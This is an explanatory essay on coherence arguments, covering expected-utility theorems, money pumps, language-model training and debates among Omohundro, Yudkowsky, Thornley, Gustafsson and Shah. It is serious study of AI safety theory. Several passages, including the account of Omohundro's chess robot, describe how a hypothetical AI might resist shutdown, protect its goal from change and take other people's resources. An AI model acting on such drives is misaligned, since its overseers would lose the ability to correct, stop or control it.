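# Coherence arguments, money pumps and large language models

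## What are coherence arguments, and why were they applied to AI?

A coherence argument is an argument that capable agents will maximize expected utility, because agents that don't can be exploited through their choices and end up worse off. An agent maximizes expected utility if it chooses as though it gave every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, and took the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Economists and philosophers worked out most of the mathematics in the 1940s and 1950s, as a theory of rational choice. From 2007 on, writers on AI safety applied it to machines. They argued that a sufficiently capable AI system, whatever its design, will come to choose in this way, and that such a system will hold on to its goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

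The first AI systems to become broadly capable were large language models, programs that learn to predict text, and the early ones did not behave much like the coherent agents the argument predicted. They may undercut the argument, or they may only have delayed its application until developers began training models by trial and error to finish long tasks. Which is true depends partly on what the theorems prove and partly on how language models behave when researchers measure their preferences and errors.

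### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

Decision theory starts from an agent's comparisons between options. A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if A ≽ B but not B ≽ A. It is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, if both A ≽ B and B ≽ A. Many options have uncertain outcomes, so the theory also covers lotteries, which yield different outcomes with stated probabilities. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise.

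A utility function u is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of a lottery L is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows where such numbers could come from. A traveller likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. That ranking doesn't show whether she likes Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or barely more than Amsterdam. We can find out by offering her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam in place of a certain trip to Bangkok, and raising the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. Suppose this happens at 3/4. If we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75. If she maximizes expected utility,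 we can use these utilities to predict her other choices. She will turn down a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam (expected utility 0.5), but she will give up Bangkok for a lottery with a 90% chance of Cardiff (0.9).

The scale is arbitrary. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 describe the same traveller, and so does any transformation au + b with a > 0. The relative distances between utilities matter, though, because they affect how lotteries are ranked. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but can reverse the ranking of two lotteries.

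### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The example assumed that the traveller averages utilities. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived that assumption from four conditions on preferences. Let X, Y and Z be any lotteries, counting a guaranteed outcome as a lottery with one prize.

- *Completeness.* For any two options the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
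- *Transitivity.* Preferences carry over along a chain: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Continuity.* No option is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it settles the matter: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.
- *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

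According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). Results of this kind are called representation theorems. They prove that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. An agent's preferences can fit this description without the agent calculating anything or storing a table of utilities.

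The theorem connects one description of preferences to another, and someone who rejects an axiom need not accept the conclusion. It does not involve loss, rivals or exploitation, so showing that breaking the axioms leaves an agent worse off requires a further argument.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

The usual way to show that an agent loses out is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it with something worse than it could have kept. The simplest one works on circular preferences. Suppose an agent starts with A. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a penny to swap an item for one it prefers.

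| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Preference behind the swap | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and a penny | C | C ≻ A | 1¢ |
| 2 | C and a penny | B | B ≻ C | 2¢ |
| 3 | B and a penny | A | A ≻ B | 3¢ |

The agent holds A again and is three pennies poorer. Refusing every offer would have left it with A and the three pennies, so it has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does better in at least one case and never does worse.

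Circular preferences can arise naturally. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 choosing among a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the higher rank when the difference in pay is $500, but the higher pay when the difference is $1,000. A dean who charges $20 per change of contract can move him through all three jobs and back to the one he started with, collecting $60.

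The obvious defence is to look ahead. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can see that it would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave it holding A but three pennies poorer. It would rather stop at C, so it makes the first swap and refuses the second, having paid one penny for something it prefers. Gustafsson accepts that foresight blocks the standard pump and builds another that foresight does not block. The agent holds A and hears up to three offers in order: pay a penny and keep A, swap A for B, or swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the trading. At the last offer, it would take C over A. At the second, it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first, it is therefore choosing between A minus a penny and B. It prefers A to B by more than a penny, so it pays for A, which it already owned and could have kept for free by refusing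 all three offers.

Money pumps also exist for violations of other axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field of AI safety, gives one for independence in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for the explanatory website Arbital. It uses the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern in human choice. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, and most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If u($0) = 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9·u($5m). The second requires 0.45·u($5m) > 0.5·u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9·u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first, so no utility function fits both preferences.

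Someone can exploit this pattern by presenting the second pair as a coin toss that leads either to nothing or to the first pair. Before the toss, the agent pays a penny to move a switch from the $1 million option to the $5 million option. If the toss goes well, it faces the first pair, wants the certain million, and pays a second penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have been cheaper in every case. Foresight helps here too, because an agent that expected to pay the second penny would not pay the first, and this weakens the demonstration. Gustafsson defends every axiom except continuity with money pumps meant to work even on agents with foresight, and defends continuity with something close to a money pump. Critics have concentrated on his case for completeness.

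The counterpart for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept given its own probabilities but that together lose money whatever happens. Yudkowsky considers someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. That person would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and 70 cents for one that pays $1 if it lands tails. The tickets cost $1.30 together and exactly one pays out, so the person loses 30 cents. Dutch books constrain how an agent's probabilities fit together, but not what it should want.

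### From exploitable choices to dangerous machines

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company, Self-Aware Systems, worked on self-improving software, applied this reasoning to AI. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) asked why a machine that came about in some complicated way should obey axioms that economists drew up. He replaced the axioms with what he called vulnerabilities, places where a system uses up space, time, matter or energy with no benefit by its own standards. For example, a system that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles and waste fuel, even if nobody is exploiting it. He claimed that a system with no such vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximizer.

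Omohundro argued that animals and people have many vulnerabilities because evolution removes only the weaknesses that harm them in situations that actually occur. He described a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, every day for a month. Its species had not evolved around shiny bumpers. A machine able to inspect and rewrite its own design could look for weaknesses in advance, so he expected economic theory to describe AI systems much better than it describes people. He thought the starting design hardly mattered. In the transcript of his 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, he says that neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms are all subject to the same pressure, and that a system will remove its irrationalities if doing so is not too burdensome.

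Omohundro also saw that the theorem requires every pair of outcomes to be comparable. In a November talk, Omohundro (2007) argued that a system may face a choice between any two outcomes and has to choose something. He spent only two sentences on this requirement, which later became the main dispute about the mathematics. In the same talk, he acknowledged that many AI systems of the time had no explicit utility function, and predicted that advanced ones would adopt one themselves if their designers did not supply it.

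*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that advanced systems will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's example is a chess robot whose utility is the number of games it wins in the future. The robot can't win games while switched off, so it will act to prevent that, although nobody programmed it to value survival. Changing its utility function would be nearly as bad, because a robot that cared about something else would win fewer games. More energy and computing power would help it win more, even if they belonged to someone else. Omohundro allows for exceptions but considers them unusual. For instance, a system might gain by adding to its utility function a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms it, and letting its enemies know.

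Yudkowsky's essay concentrates on the first half of this reasoning. In one of his examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. No single exchange rate fits all her trades, and she ends up with three fewer apples than she started with. The example doesn't require circular preferences or anyone trying to trick her. A hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget is in a similar position. Unless his spending fits some consistent price per life, he could save more people by spending the same money differently. His spending can fit such a price even if he finds the idea repugnant and never thinks of a figure.

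The essay's claims are more careful than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and cites the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as an actual example. He acknowledges that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. He concludes that if people cannot catch an advanced machine wasting what it values, they should expect it to look from the outside at least roughly like an expected-utility maximizer.

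Put together, the two writers' reasoning runs as follows. Each step is followed by the question, or questions, on which it depends.

1. An agent whose choices cannot be described as maximizing expected utility will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy. *Must an agent maximize expected utility to avoid being exploited?*
2. Dominated strategies waste things the agent values, and sufficiently capable systems will stop wasting them. *Do language models have consistent preferences, and do they act on them? Do more capable models fail consistently or erratically?*
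3. So sufficiently capable systems will maximize expected utility, at least approximately. *Can an agent be trained to be capable without complete preferences?*
4. A system that maximizes expected utility pursues goals, in the ordinary sense of steering toward some outcomes and away from others. *Does maximizing expected utility mean pursuing goals?* (Critics reply that some utility function fits any behaviour at all.)
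5. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps that goal and controls more resources, so such a system will resist interference. *Does reinforcement learning on long tasks make models pursue goals more consistently?*

Step 2 assumes more than it states, because a possible loss does not by itself make a system change its preferences. Katja Grace argues in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) that the system must be able to detect the flaw in its preferences, the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to bother with, the prospect of loss must motivate the system to become coherent, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. Developers could alter them instead, but they would be aiming for a system that wants what they want, with coherence as a by-product. Grace concludes that there is some pressure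 toward coherence but that, for all anyone knows, it may often be too weak to matter.

### How a language model is made

Omohundro's machine rewrites itself to serve a goal it already has, whereas people develop language models in stages and run each stage.

The first stage is text prediction. Developers train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, on a very large collection of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of such steps, the result is a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. To generate text, a program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds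 it to the text and repeats. A base model can continue a recipe or a villain's monologue equally readily. Its training scores each prediction against text that already exists, so a prediction can't score better by changing what comes next.

Next, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They usually start by training it to predict the text of sample conversations in which the assistant answers well. Then they show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use these judgments to train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer people choose. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring what it tries and adjusting it to score higher.

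Developers can also apply reinforcement learning to tasks with a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, and each complete attempt, from prompt to finish, is called a rollout. A checker scores the rollouts, and the training program makes the choices in the successful ones more probable. The score here depends on the result of the whole rollout, which may come hundreds of steps after the choice that determined it.

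An agent scaffold, which is ordinary software, comes last. It gives the model a task, passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, feeds the results back as text, stores notes, and keeps calling the model until the task is done.

The first widely used models had been trained mainly on text prediction and human preferences. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it ran only when a user sent a message, and stopped once it had answered. It carried nothing over between conversations and could not change its own parameters, so it could not do the self-repair on which Omohundro's argument relied. What it seemed to want depended on the prompt. The same model would argue for a policy and then against it, or play a pacifist and then a general. It had no ongoing project that switching it off would interrupt. Omohundro had defined an intelligent system as one that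 tries to accomplish some goal through the actions most likely to achieve it, and it is not clear that a chat model of this kind met the definition. A year and a half before ChatGPT's release, AI Impacts had noted that coherence arguments apply only to things with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

A model that has learned from scored rollouts and runs inside a scaffold is closer to the chess robot. It has persistence within a task, meaning that it can keep working toward one result for hours in a single run, through many steps and obstacles. The chess robot also had stable goals across contexts. Its goal was to win chess games whatever anyone asked of it, even when someone tried to switch it off.

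## Must an agent maximize expected utility to avoid being exploited?

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid being exploited. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher posting as EJT, checked those theorems in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and found that none of them proves this. According to him, nobody has proved that every agent whose preferences can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. He argues that such an agent can be safe in every situation, so long as it knows what offers are coming and remembers what it has turned down.

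### What the theorems prove

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes the probabilities in each lottery as given. In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. His agent chooses among acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. Carrying an umbrella, for example, leaves you dry if it rains and encumbered if it doesn't. If the agent prefers a bet that pays $100 if it rains to one that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, we can infer that it considers rain more likely than heads. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy his axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, given some probability function and some utility function. His axioms include completeness, transitivity and a condition similar to independence, which requires the agent to disregard any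 state in which the two acts it is comparing have the same outcome.

The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, from the 1960s, does not separate acts from states. The agent ranks propositions, such as "it rains" or "I take the umbrella". The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is given that the proposition is true. One axiom requires that if the agent prefers P to Q, and they can't both be true, then "P or Q" ranks between them. The theorem again assumes completeness and transitivity.

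These are representation theorems, like the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and as Thornley points out, they don't concern losses. Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they constrain only beliefs.

The complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, is the best candidate because it does concern dominated strategies. Suppose a doctor must decide whom to treat using a test that is right for 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. Leaving a sick patient untreated and treating a healthy one each count as one error.

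| Policy | Errors per sick patient | Errors per healthy patient |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0 | 1 |
| Treat no one | 1 | 0 |
| Treat those who test positive | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Treat those who test negative | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Treating only those who test negative is dominated, since treating only those who test positive does better whether the patient is sick or healthy. Each of the other policies minimizes expected errors for some probability of illness. Treating no one is best if fewer than 10% of patients are sick, treating everyone is best if more than 90% are, and following the test is best in between. The theorem, as Thornley states it, generalizes this pattern: a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability.

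However, the table already contained numbers for how bad each result was, and the theorem does not supply them. It assumes that the agent's preferences over actions in each circumstance are complete and transitive. Suppose that treatment cures the patient but destroys her hearing, and that the doctor neither prefers this to leaving her ill nor is indifferent between the two. Then there is no number to write in the table. As Thornley explains, the proof breaks down here because it represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in each circumstance. A line (or, with more circumstances, a hyperplane) separates the available policies from everything that would dominate the chosen one, and its slope gives the probabilities. Without complete preferences there are no coordinates, so there is no line from which to derive probabilities.

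Thornley finds the same gap in Omohundro's attempt to derive expected utility maximization from a lack of vulnerabilities. Omohundro argues only against circular preferences, but transitivity requires more than avoiding those. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but can't compare A with C, violates transitivity without having circular preferences.

### Choosing without comparing

Omohundro assumed completeness because a system facing two outcomes has to choose something. But the system could choose arbitrarily, and an arbitrary choice doesn't show that it is indifferent between them.

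Thornley uses two examples to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. Someone choosing between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills is indifferent, because they have no preference but would prefer either pot if it held an eleventh bill. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. This is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives small improvements or reductions in one of the options, and completeness rules it out.

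Gustafsson, who defends completeness, uses the same test. He notes that relabelling an expected utility maximizer's indifference as "gaps" would not make the agent easier to exploit. A gap matters in practice only if it survives small changes. If the slightest change would settle a lack of preference, he treats it as indifference.

### The pump against incomplete preferences

An agent holds A, which it prefers to A⁻, the same thing with a penny less. It can't compare a third option, B, with either of them. In a pump that Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, someone offers the agent B in exchange for A, and then A⁻ in exchange for B. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it may accept both and end up with A⁻ when it could have kept A.

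Unlike the agent with circular preferences, which wanted each swap, this agent merely doesn't mind them, so it can refuse one without giving up anything it prefers. Thornley proposes that it follow a rule of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. If the agent has given up A for B, it then refuses A⁻, which is worse than A, and keeps B. It is no worse off by its own preferences, because it doesn't prefer A to B.

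The rule requires an agent to remember what it passed up. An agent that started with B can accept A⁻ without following a dominated strategy, but one that passed up A for B must refuse it. An agent that knows only that it holds B can't tell which case it is in.

The agent also needs foresight if the rule is never to make it act against its preferences. Suppose the agent can take A now or go on to a choice between B and C. If it looks ahead, it will go on only if at least one of B and C is not worse than A. The rule could then make it act against its preferences only by excluding B, because B is worse than A, and leaving C when the agent prefers B to C. But if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, and its strict preferences are transitive, it also prefers A to C. Both options would then be worse than A, so the agent would have taken A. This argument also assumes that the agent knows which trades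 are coming and can work backward from its later choices.

One commenter on the post described an agent that turns down X for a gamble it rightly prefers, loses the gamble, and is then offered X minus a penny in exchange for the worthless outcome. The original rule would require it to refuse. Thornley agreed that this was wrong and restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new in the meantime about how its gambles turned out.

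The assumption about foresight is harder to repair. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, with a gap between A and C, may take C when offered A or C. It will then pay a penny to trade up to B and another to trade up to A, ending with A and two pennies fewer. The rule would prevent this, because B is worse than the A it turned down, but only by making the agent refuse a trade it wants. If the agent knows about the trades in advance, it can take A at the start. Thornley later wrote that he had become less convinced that advanced AI systems would know their trades in advance, and that there may be reason after all to expect them to have transitive preferences. He maintained his position on completeness. An agent with complete preferences can also lose out if it doesn't know what trades are coming. If it passes up A because it expects to be offered A plus a dollar, and is then offered only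 A minus a dollar, it ends up with less than it could have had.

The rule may also make an agent's preferences look more complete as it gains experience. Each option it turns down restricts what it can accept later, and after a sufficiently varied history it must behave as if it could compare every pair of options. That could take a very long time, or never happen, depending on the choices the agent faces.

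### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the gap in the agent's preferences makes it exploitable. Whenever the agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a cycle, and he would expect no objection because the agent had no preference between them. He concluded that at least one coherence theorem exists, since this argument for completeness, the usual money pump for transitivity and the complete class theorem together yield one.

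Yudkowsky's reply shows that an agent is exploitable if it accepts every swap it has no preference against. An agent following Thornley's rule refuses a swap that would leave it worse off than something it gave up earlier. The reply therefore extends to all agents with gaps in their preferences only if we assume that they choose without regard to their past.

Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that steers the future, doesn't maximize expected utility and is not dominated. He observed that one can't exploit a rock, but only because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock can be represented as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent with a gap between A and B and between A⁻ and B. This meets the logical challenge but doesn't explain what such an agent would do.

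Yudkowsky also pointed out that an agent can follow a dominated strategy by passing up free money as well as by paying it out, and the rule doesn't answer this point. Another commenter replied that a gap in an agent's preferences needn't be so wide that the agent refuses large gains. An agent that can't compare an apple with a banana can still accept a banana and $10,000 for its apple. But some gains may be reachable only through a swap the agent has no preference for, and such gains mattered in a separate debate about committees.

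### Gustafsson's stronger pump

Gustafsson accepts that the two-swap pump doesn't force anyone to lose. The exploiter could end up having only traded B for A, which may not be a profit. He therefore builds a pump in which, if his premises are right, an agent with gaps is required to pay at the first offer. The agent starts with A, knows every offer in advance, and can't compare A with B even if either costs a penny or two.

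| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minus one penny | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | A minus two pennies | Goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | B minus one penny | Keeps A |

We can work backward from the last offer. At offer 4, the agent can't compare B minus a penny with A, so it might take either. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with B minus a penny, which is worse than the B on offer, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to B. So it should take B. That makes offer 2 a choice between A minus two pennies and B, which it can't compare, so it might take either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave it with A minus two pennies, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to A minus one penny. So it pays the penny, even though it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

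The reasoning at offers 1 and 3 uses a principle of precaution, on which an agent shouldn't go on to a choice that might leave it with a worse version of what it can have now, if that choice offers nothing better. Gustafsson derives this principle from the two-swap pump. Taking both swaps is irrational, because the agent knowingly ends up with A⁻ when it could have kept A. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices must be irrational. He argues that it can't be the exchange of B for A⁻, because A is no longer available by then and the agent doesn't prefer B to A⁻, so it must be the exchange of A for B. Whether that exchange is irrational can't depend on what the agent will do afterward, so it is irrational even if the agent goes on to refuse A⁻.

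The argument depends on the premise that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from it, which he calls decision-tree separability. He treats a lost option as a sunk cost, so turning down A⁻ because one used to have A would be like finishing a bad meal because one has paid for it. Later in the book, he argues against trying to escape money pumps by being resolute and sticking to a plan.

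Thornley rejects separability as a description of what AI systems will do. An agent that follows his rule would not take B minus a penny at offer 4 if it had turned down B at offer 3, and would not take A minus two pennies if it had turned down A minus one. It can therefore refuse the first offer without risking the losses that were supposed to justify paying. The pump works only on agents that ignore their past choices, whether or not it is rational to consider them.

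A commenter under Thornley's post objected to the principle of precaution itself. The commenter imagined someone with no preference between apples and bananas who can have a banana now, or wait for a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana. Gustafsson's principle would require taking the banana now, even if the person were almost certain to choose the apple later. The commenter suspected that the principle seems plausible because we imagine the apple and the banana as equally good, in which case any chance of ending up with the worse banana would be enough reason not to wait. With a preferential gap, that chance wouldn't settle the choice. Gustafsson anticipates part of this objection, that an agent might be certain it would pick B at a later choice because it always breaks ties that way. He replies that his derivation assumes nothing about the agent's beliefs. But the derivation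 does assume separability, so the objection leads back to the disagreement about that assumption.

If the case for completeness fails, transitivity, independence and continuity lose support too, because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for them assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

### Committees with vetoes

Markets are a more concrete example of a system with gaps in its preferences that still resists exploitation. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that outsiders can't make a sure profit from a market of utility-maximizing traders, even though the market as a whole doesn't maximize a utility function. Two markets with the same total stock of goods may respond differently to the same offer if past trades distributed wealth differently among their traders. Each trader can refuse a deal that makes them worse off, so the market will refuse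 some trades and also their reverse.

He generalized this to single agents. We can describe an agent that won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, as a committee of two members. One member cares about pepperoni, the other cares about mushrooms, and each can veto any trade. The committee prefers one option to another only if it makes at least one member better off and neither worse off.

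We can still assign numbers to the options in a looser sense. Suppose we draw an arrow from each option to every option the agent prefers to it. If the arrows never form a circle, we can line up the options so that every arrow points forward, and use each option's position as its "weak utility". The agent never trades toward a lower number. But a higher number no longer implies a preference, since we could put pepperoni before mushroom or mushroom before pepperoni, and either order would be consistent with what the agent does.

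Vetoes protect the committee from the pump above because the committee never trades A for B. But Thornley pointed out that vetoes can also make an agent miss a gain. Suppose someone offers to swap A for B and then B for A plus a dollar. An agent that trades only for things it strictly prefers refuses the first swap. It ends up with A when it could have had A and a dollar, so its strategy is dominated. Thornley's rule allows the agent to make both swaps.

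Wentworth and David Lorell later reconsidered the idea in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), arguing that committee members who keep vetoing each other's gains have a reason to bargain. Suppose one of two offers will arrive, with equal probability. One would raise the first member's utility by 3 and lower the second's by 1, and the other would do the reverse. With vetoes, the committee refuses either offer. If the members agree beforehand to accept whichever one comes, each expects to gain ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1, so both should agree. From then on the committee accepts trades as if it were maximizing the sum of the members' utilities, and it can compare options that it couldn't before. If members can make enough agreements of this kind, the committee's preferences no longer have gaps.

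This is a better argument for completeness than the pump, because it points to a benefit that the agent itself would recognize. But it works only if the members can bind themselves before they know which offer will arrive, and if both expect to gain. If only the offer that favours the first member ever comes, the second has no reason to agree unless the first can compensate it. The agent must also have something like members. A gap in its preferences could come from missing information or limits on computation, and then there are no members to make a deal.

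The agent in this example also doesn't have to revise its preferences. Before an offer arrives, every member prefers a plan to accept whichever offer comes over a plan to refuse both, so the agent as a whole prefers it too. When an offer comes, the agent has no strict preference against accepting it. An agent that can follow through on plans gets the full gain and keeps its preference gaps wherever it made no plan. It will behave like a utility maximizer in the situations it planned for, which may or may not be most of the situations it faces.

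### From what is rational to what will happen

Gustafsson argues that incomplete preferences are irrational, while writers on AI safety want to predict how AI systems will behave. For his argument, he needs only one possible situation in which such preferences lead to a loss, however unlikely, because he thinks rationality shouldn't depend on luck. He explicitly doesn't claim that money pumps are likely or that avoiding them is useful, but we would need those claims to predict an AI system's behavior.

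The philosopher Adam Bales examines this step in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, published in *Philosophical Studies*. He rejects three claims that, according to Riley Harris's summary for the Global Priorities Institute, would together let us predict what AI systems will do: that they will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximize it.

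One of his reasons concerns the continuity axiom. An agent that violates it might refuse to accept any chance of some terrible outcome. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% chance of that outcome, and the same penny to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance. Many people would call that foolish, but the agent gets something it cares about for its penny, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss. Bales imagines an AI system that gives infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people. It could behave this way without being easy to exploit, because a stranger who asked it for £100 to prevent such suffering would have to convince it that this was the best use of the money.

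AI systems might be expected to avoid exploitation because developers work hard to make them competent and discard the less competent ones. But Grace's doubt about how much pressure possible losses exert applies here too, because a system that would lose a penny to a series of offers nobody makes performs as well in training as one that wouldn't.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that the results Thornley cited plainly are theorems about coherence, and that most of the writers Thornley criticized had never claimed that every advanced system must satisfy the axioms exactly. He said it is trivial to imagine a powerful AI that violates them in one respect that never matters. Thornley replied that his point was different, because his agents would be safe from exploitation even if an adversary could arrange every choice they faced. They may also have any number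 of gaps in their preferences, and an agent with many gaps could behave quite unlike a utility maximizer.

A later review of the post on the same forum went further and accused Thornley of attacking a weak version of the argument. The reviewer wrote that people study AI safety because they care about systems that pursue goals, and that the question is which mathematics describes such systems best. In the reviewer's view, the theorems are moderate evidence for expected utility, since their assumptions match many intuitions about rational pursuit of goals. The reviewer found stronger evidence in the fields built on expected utility, including control theory, learning theory and game theory, and argued that a critic should show where these fields go wrong and what would do better. This is a reasonable defence of expected utility as a modelling tool, but it doesn't restore the original argument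 that an agent with some other kind of preferences would change them to avoid losses. Thornley was most concerned to deny that claim. He allowed that people trying to build the most powerful agent they can might well end up with something close to an expected-utility maximizer.

Nobody in the exchange disputes the theorems or defends circular preferences for an agent that wants to keep its money. The participants disagree about whether a capable agent will disregard options it has already turned down, as separability requires, and whether it will know enough about future offers to follow Thornley's rule without disadvantage. They also disagree about whether agents with gaps in their preferences would use contracts to remove them, and whether the losses and missed gains would be large enough in practice for training to remove the gaps.

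Habryka also argued that completeness seems reasonable, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system that lacks it and doesn't look stupid. Another commenter suggested two examples, a system that would need too much computation to work out preferences over every possible trade, and one that learns to imitate people, whose own preferences are incomplete. Gustafsson's answer to the computation problem is that an agent needs only a method for ranking two options when they come up, just as a calculator needs only a method for adding numbers and doesn't store the sum of every pair. The second example is harder to dismiss, because copying human preferences faithfully would mean copying the gaps. Thornley has since proposed creating gaps on purpose, by training agents to lack preferences about how long they keep running.

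## Does maximizing expected utility mean pursuing goals?

Omohundro drew his conclusions about survival and resources for machines that pursue goals. Even if we could describe every capable AI system as maximizing expected utility, we would still have to show that maximizing expected utility means pursuing goals before applying his conclusions. Rohin Shah (2018) argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that it doesn't. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, including behaviour that nobody would call the pursuit of a goal, so we can't infer from the description alone that a system will gather resources or resist being switched off.

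### A utility function for twitching

Shah starts from a system's policy, a rule that fixes what it does after every possible history of observations and actions. He then defines a utility function from the policy itself:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The system scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so the system maximizes this function perfectly.

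Suppose a robot's motors are wired to a random number generator, and over three seconds it twitches left, right and right again. There are eight possible sequences of three twitches, and we can give a utility of 1 to the one that occurred and 0 to the other seven. The robot has then achieved the highest possible utility. Scoring whole histories also avoids a small problem with giving a point for each step that follows the robot's policy. If a robot could prolong its run by departing from its policy once, it would lose one point but might gain many more later. A step-by-step version therefore has to award nothing after the first departure.

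This is all consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns how preferences over outcomes extend to lotteries. Whoever applies the theorem decides what counts as an outcome. If the axioms hold, four numbers are enough to work out every choice among the infinitely many lotteries over four outcomes, but the theorem doesn't restrict what those numbers are. Without chance, the axioms require little more than that preferences form a consistent order, and an observer who sees a system produce one history can always choose an order that ranks that history first.

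We have to know how the robot twitches before we can write down its utility function, so we can't use the function to predict what it will do. The same method would produce a utility function for a robot that seizes a power station. Since any system can be described as maximizing the expected value of some utility function, that description isn't enough to show that a system is dangerous.

Shah gives two more examples, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A" and one that follows a table of actions filled in at random. Nobody can exploit either, because neither seems to want anything it could lose. Shah argues that such agents could still be intelligent, since an agent could contain an accurate model of the world, and know how to bring about various outcomes, without this affecting what it does. He agrees that nobody would build one, but that is a fact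 about the people who build AI systems, and he was disputing the claim that intelligence alone implies goals. He also accepts that a system with an explicit utility function inside it would usually pursue goals, because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down.

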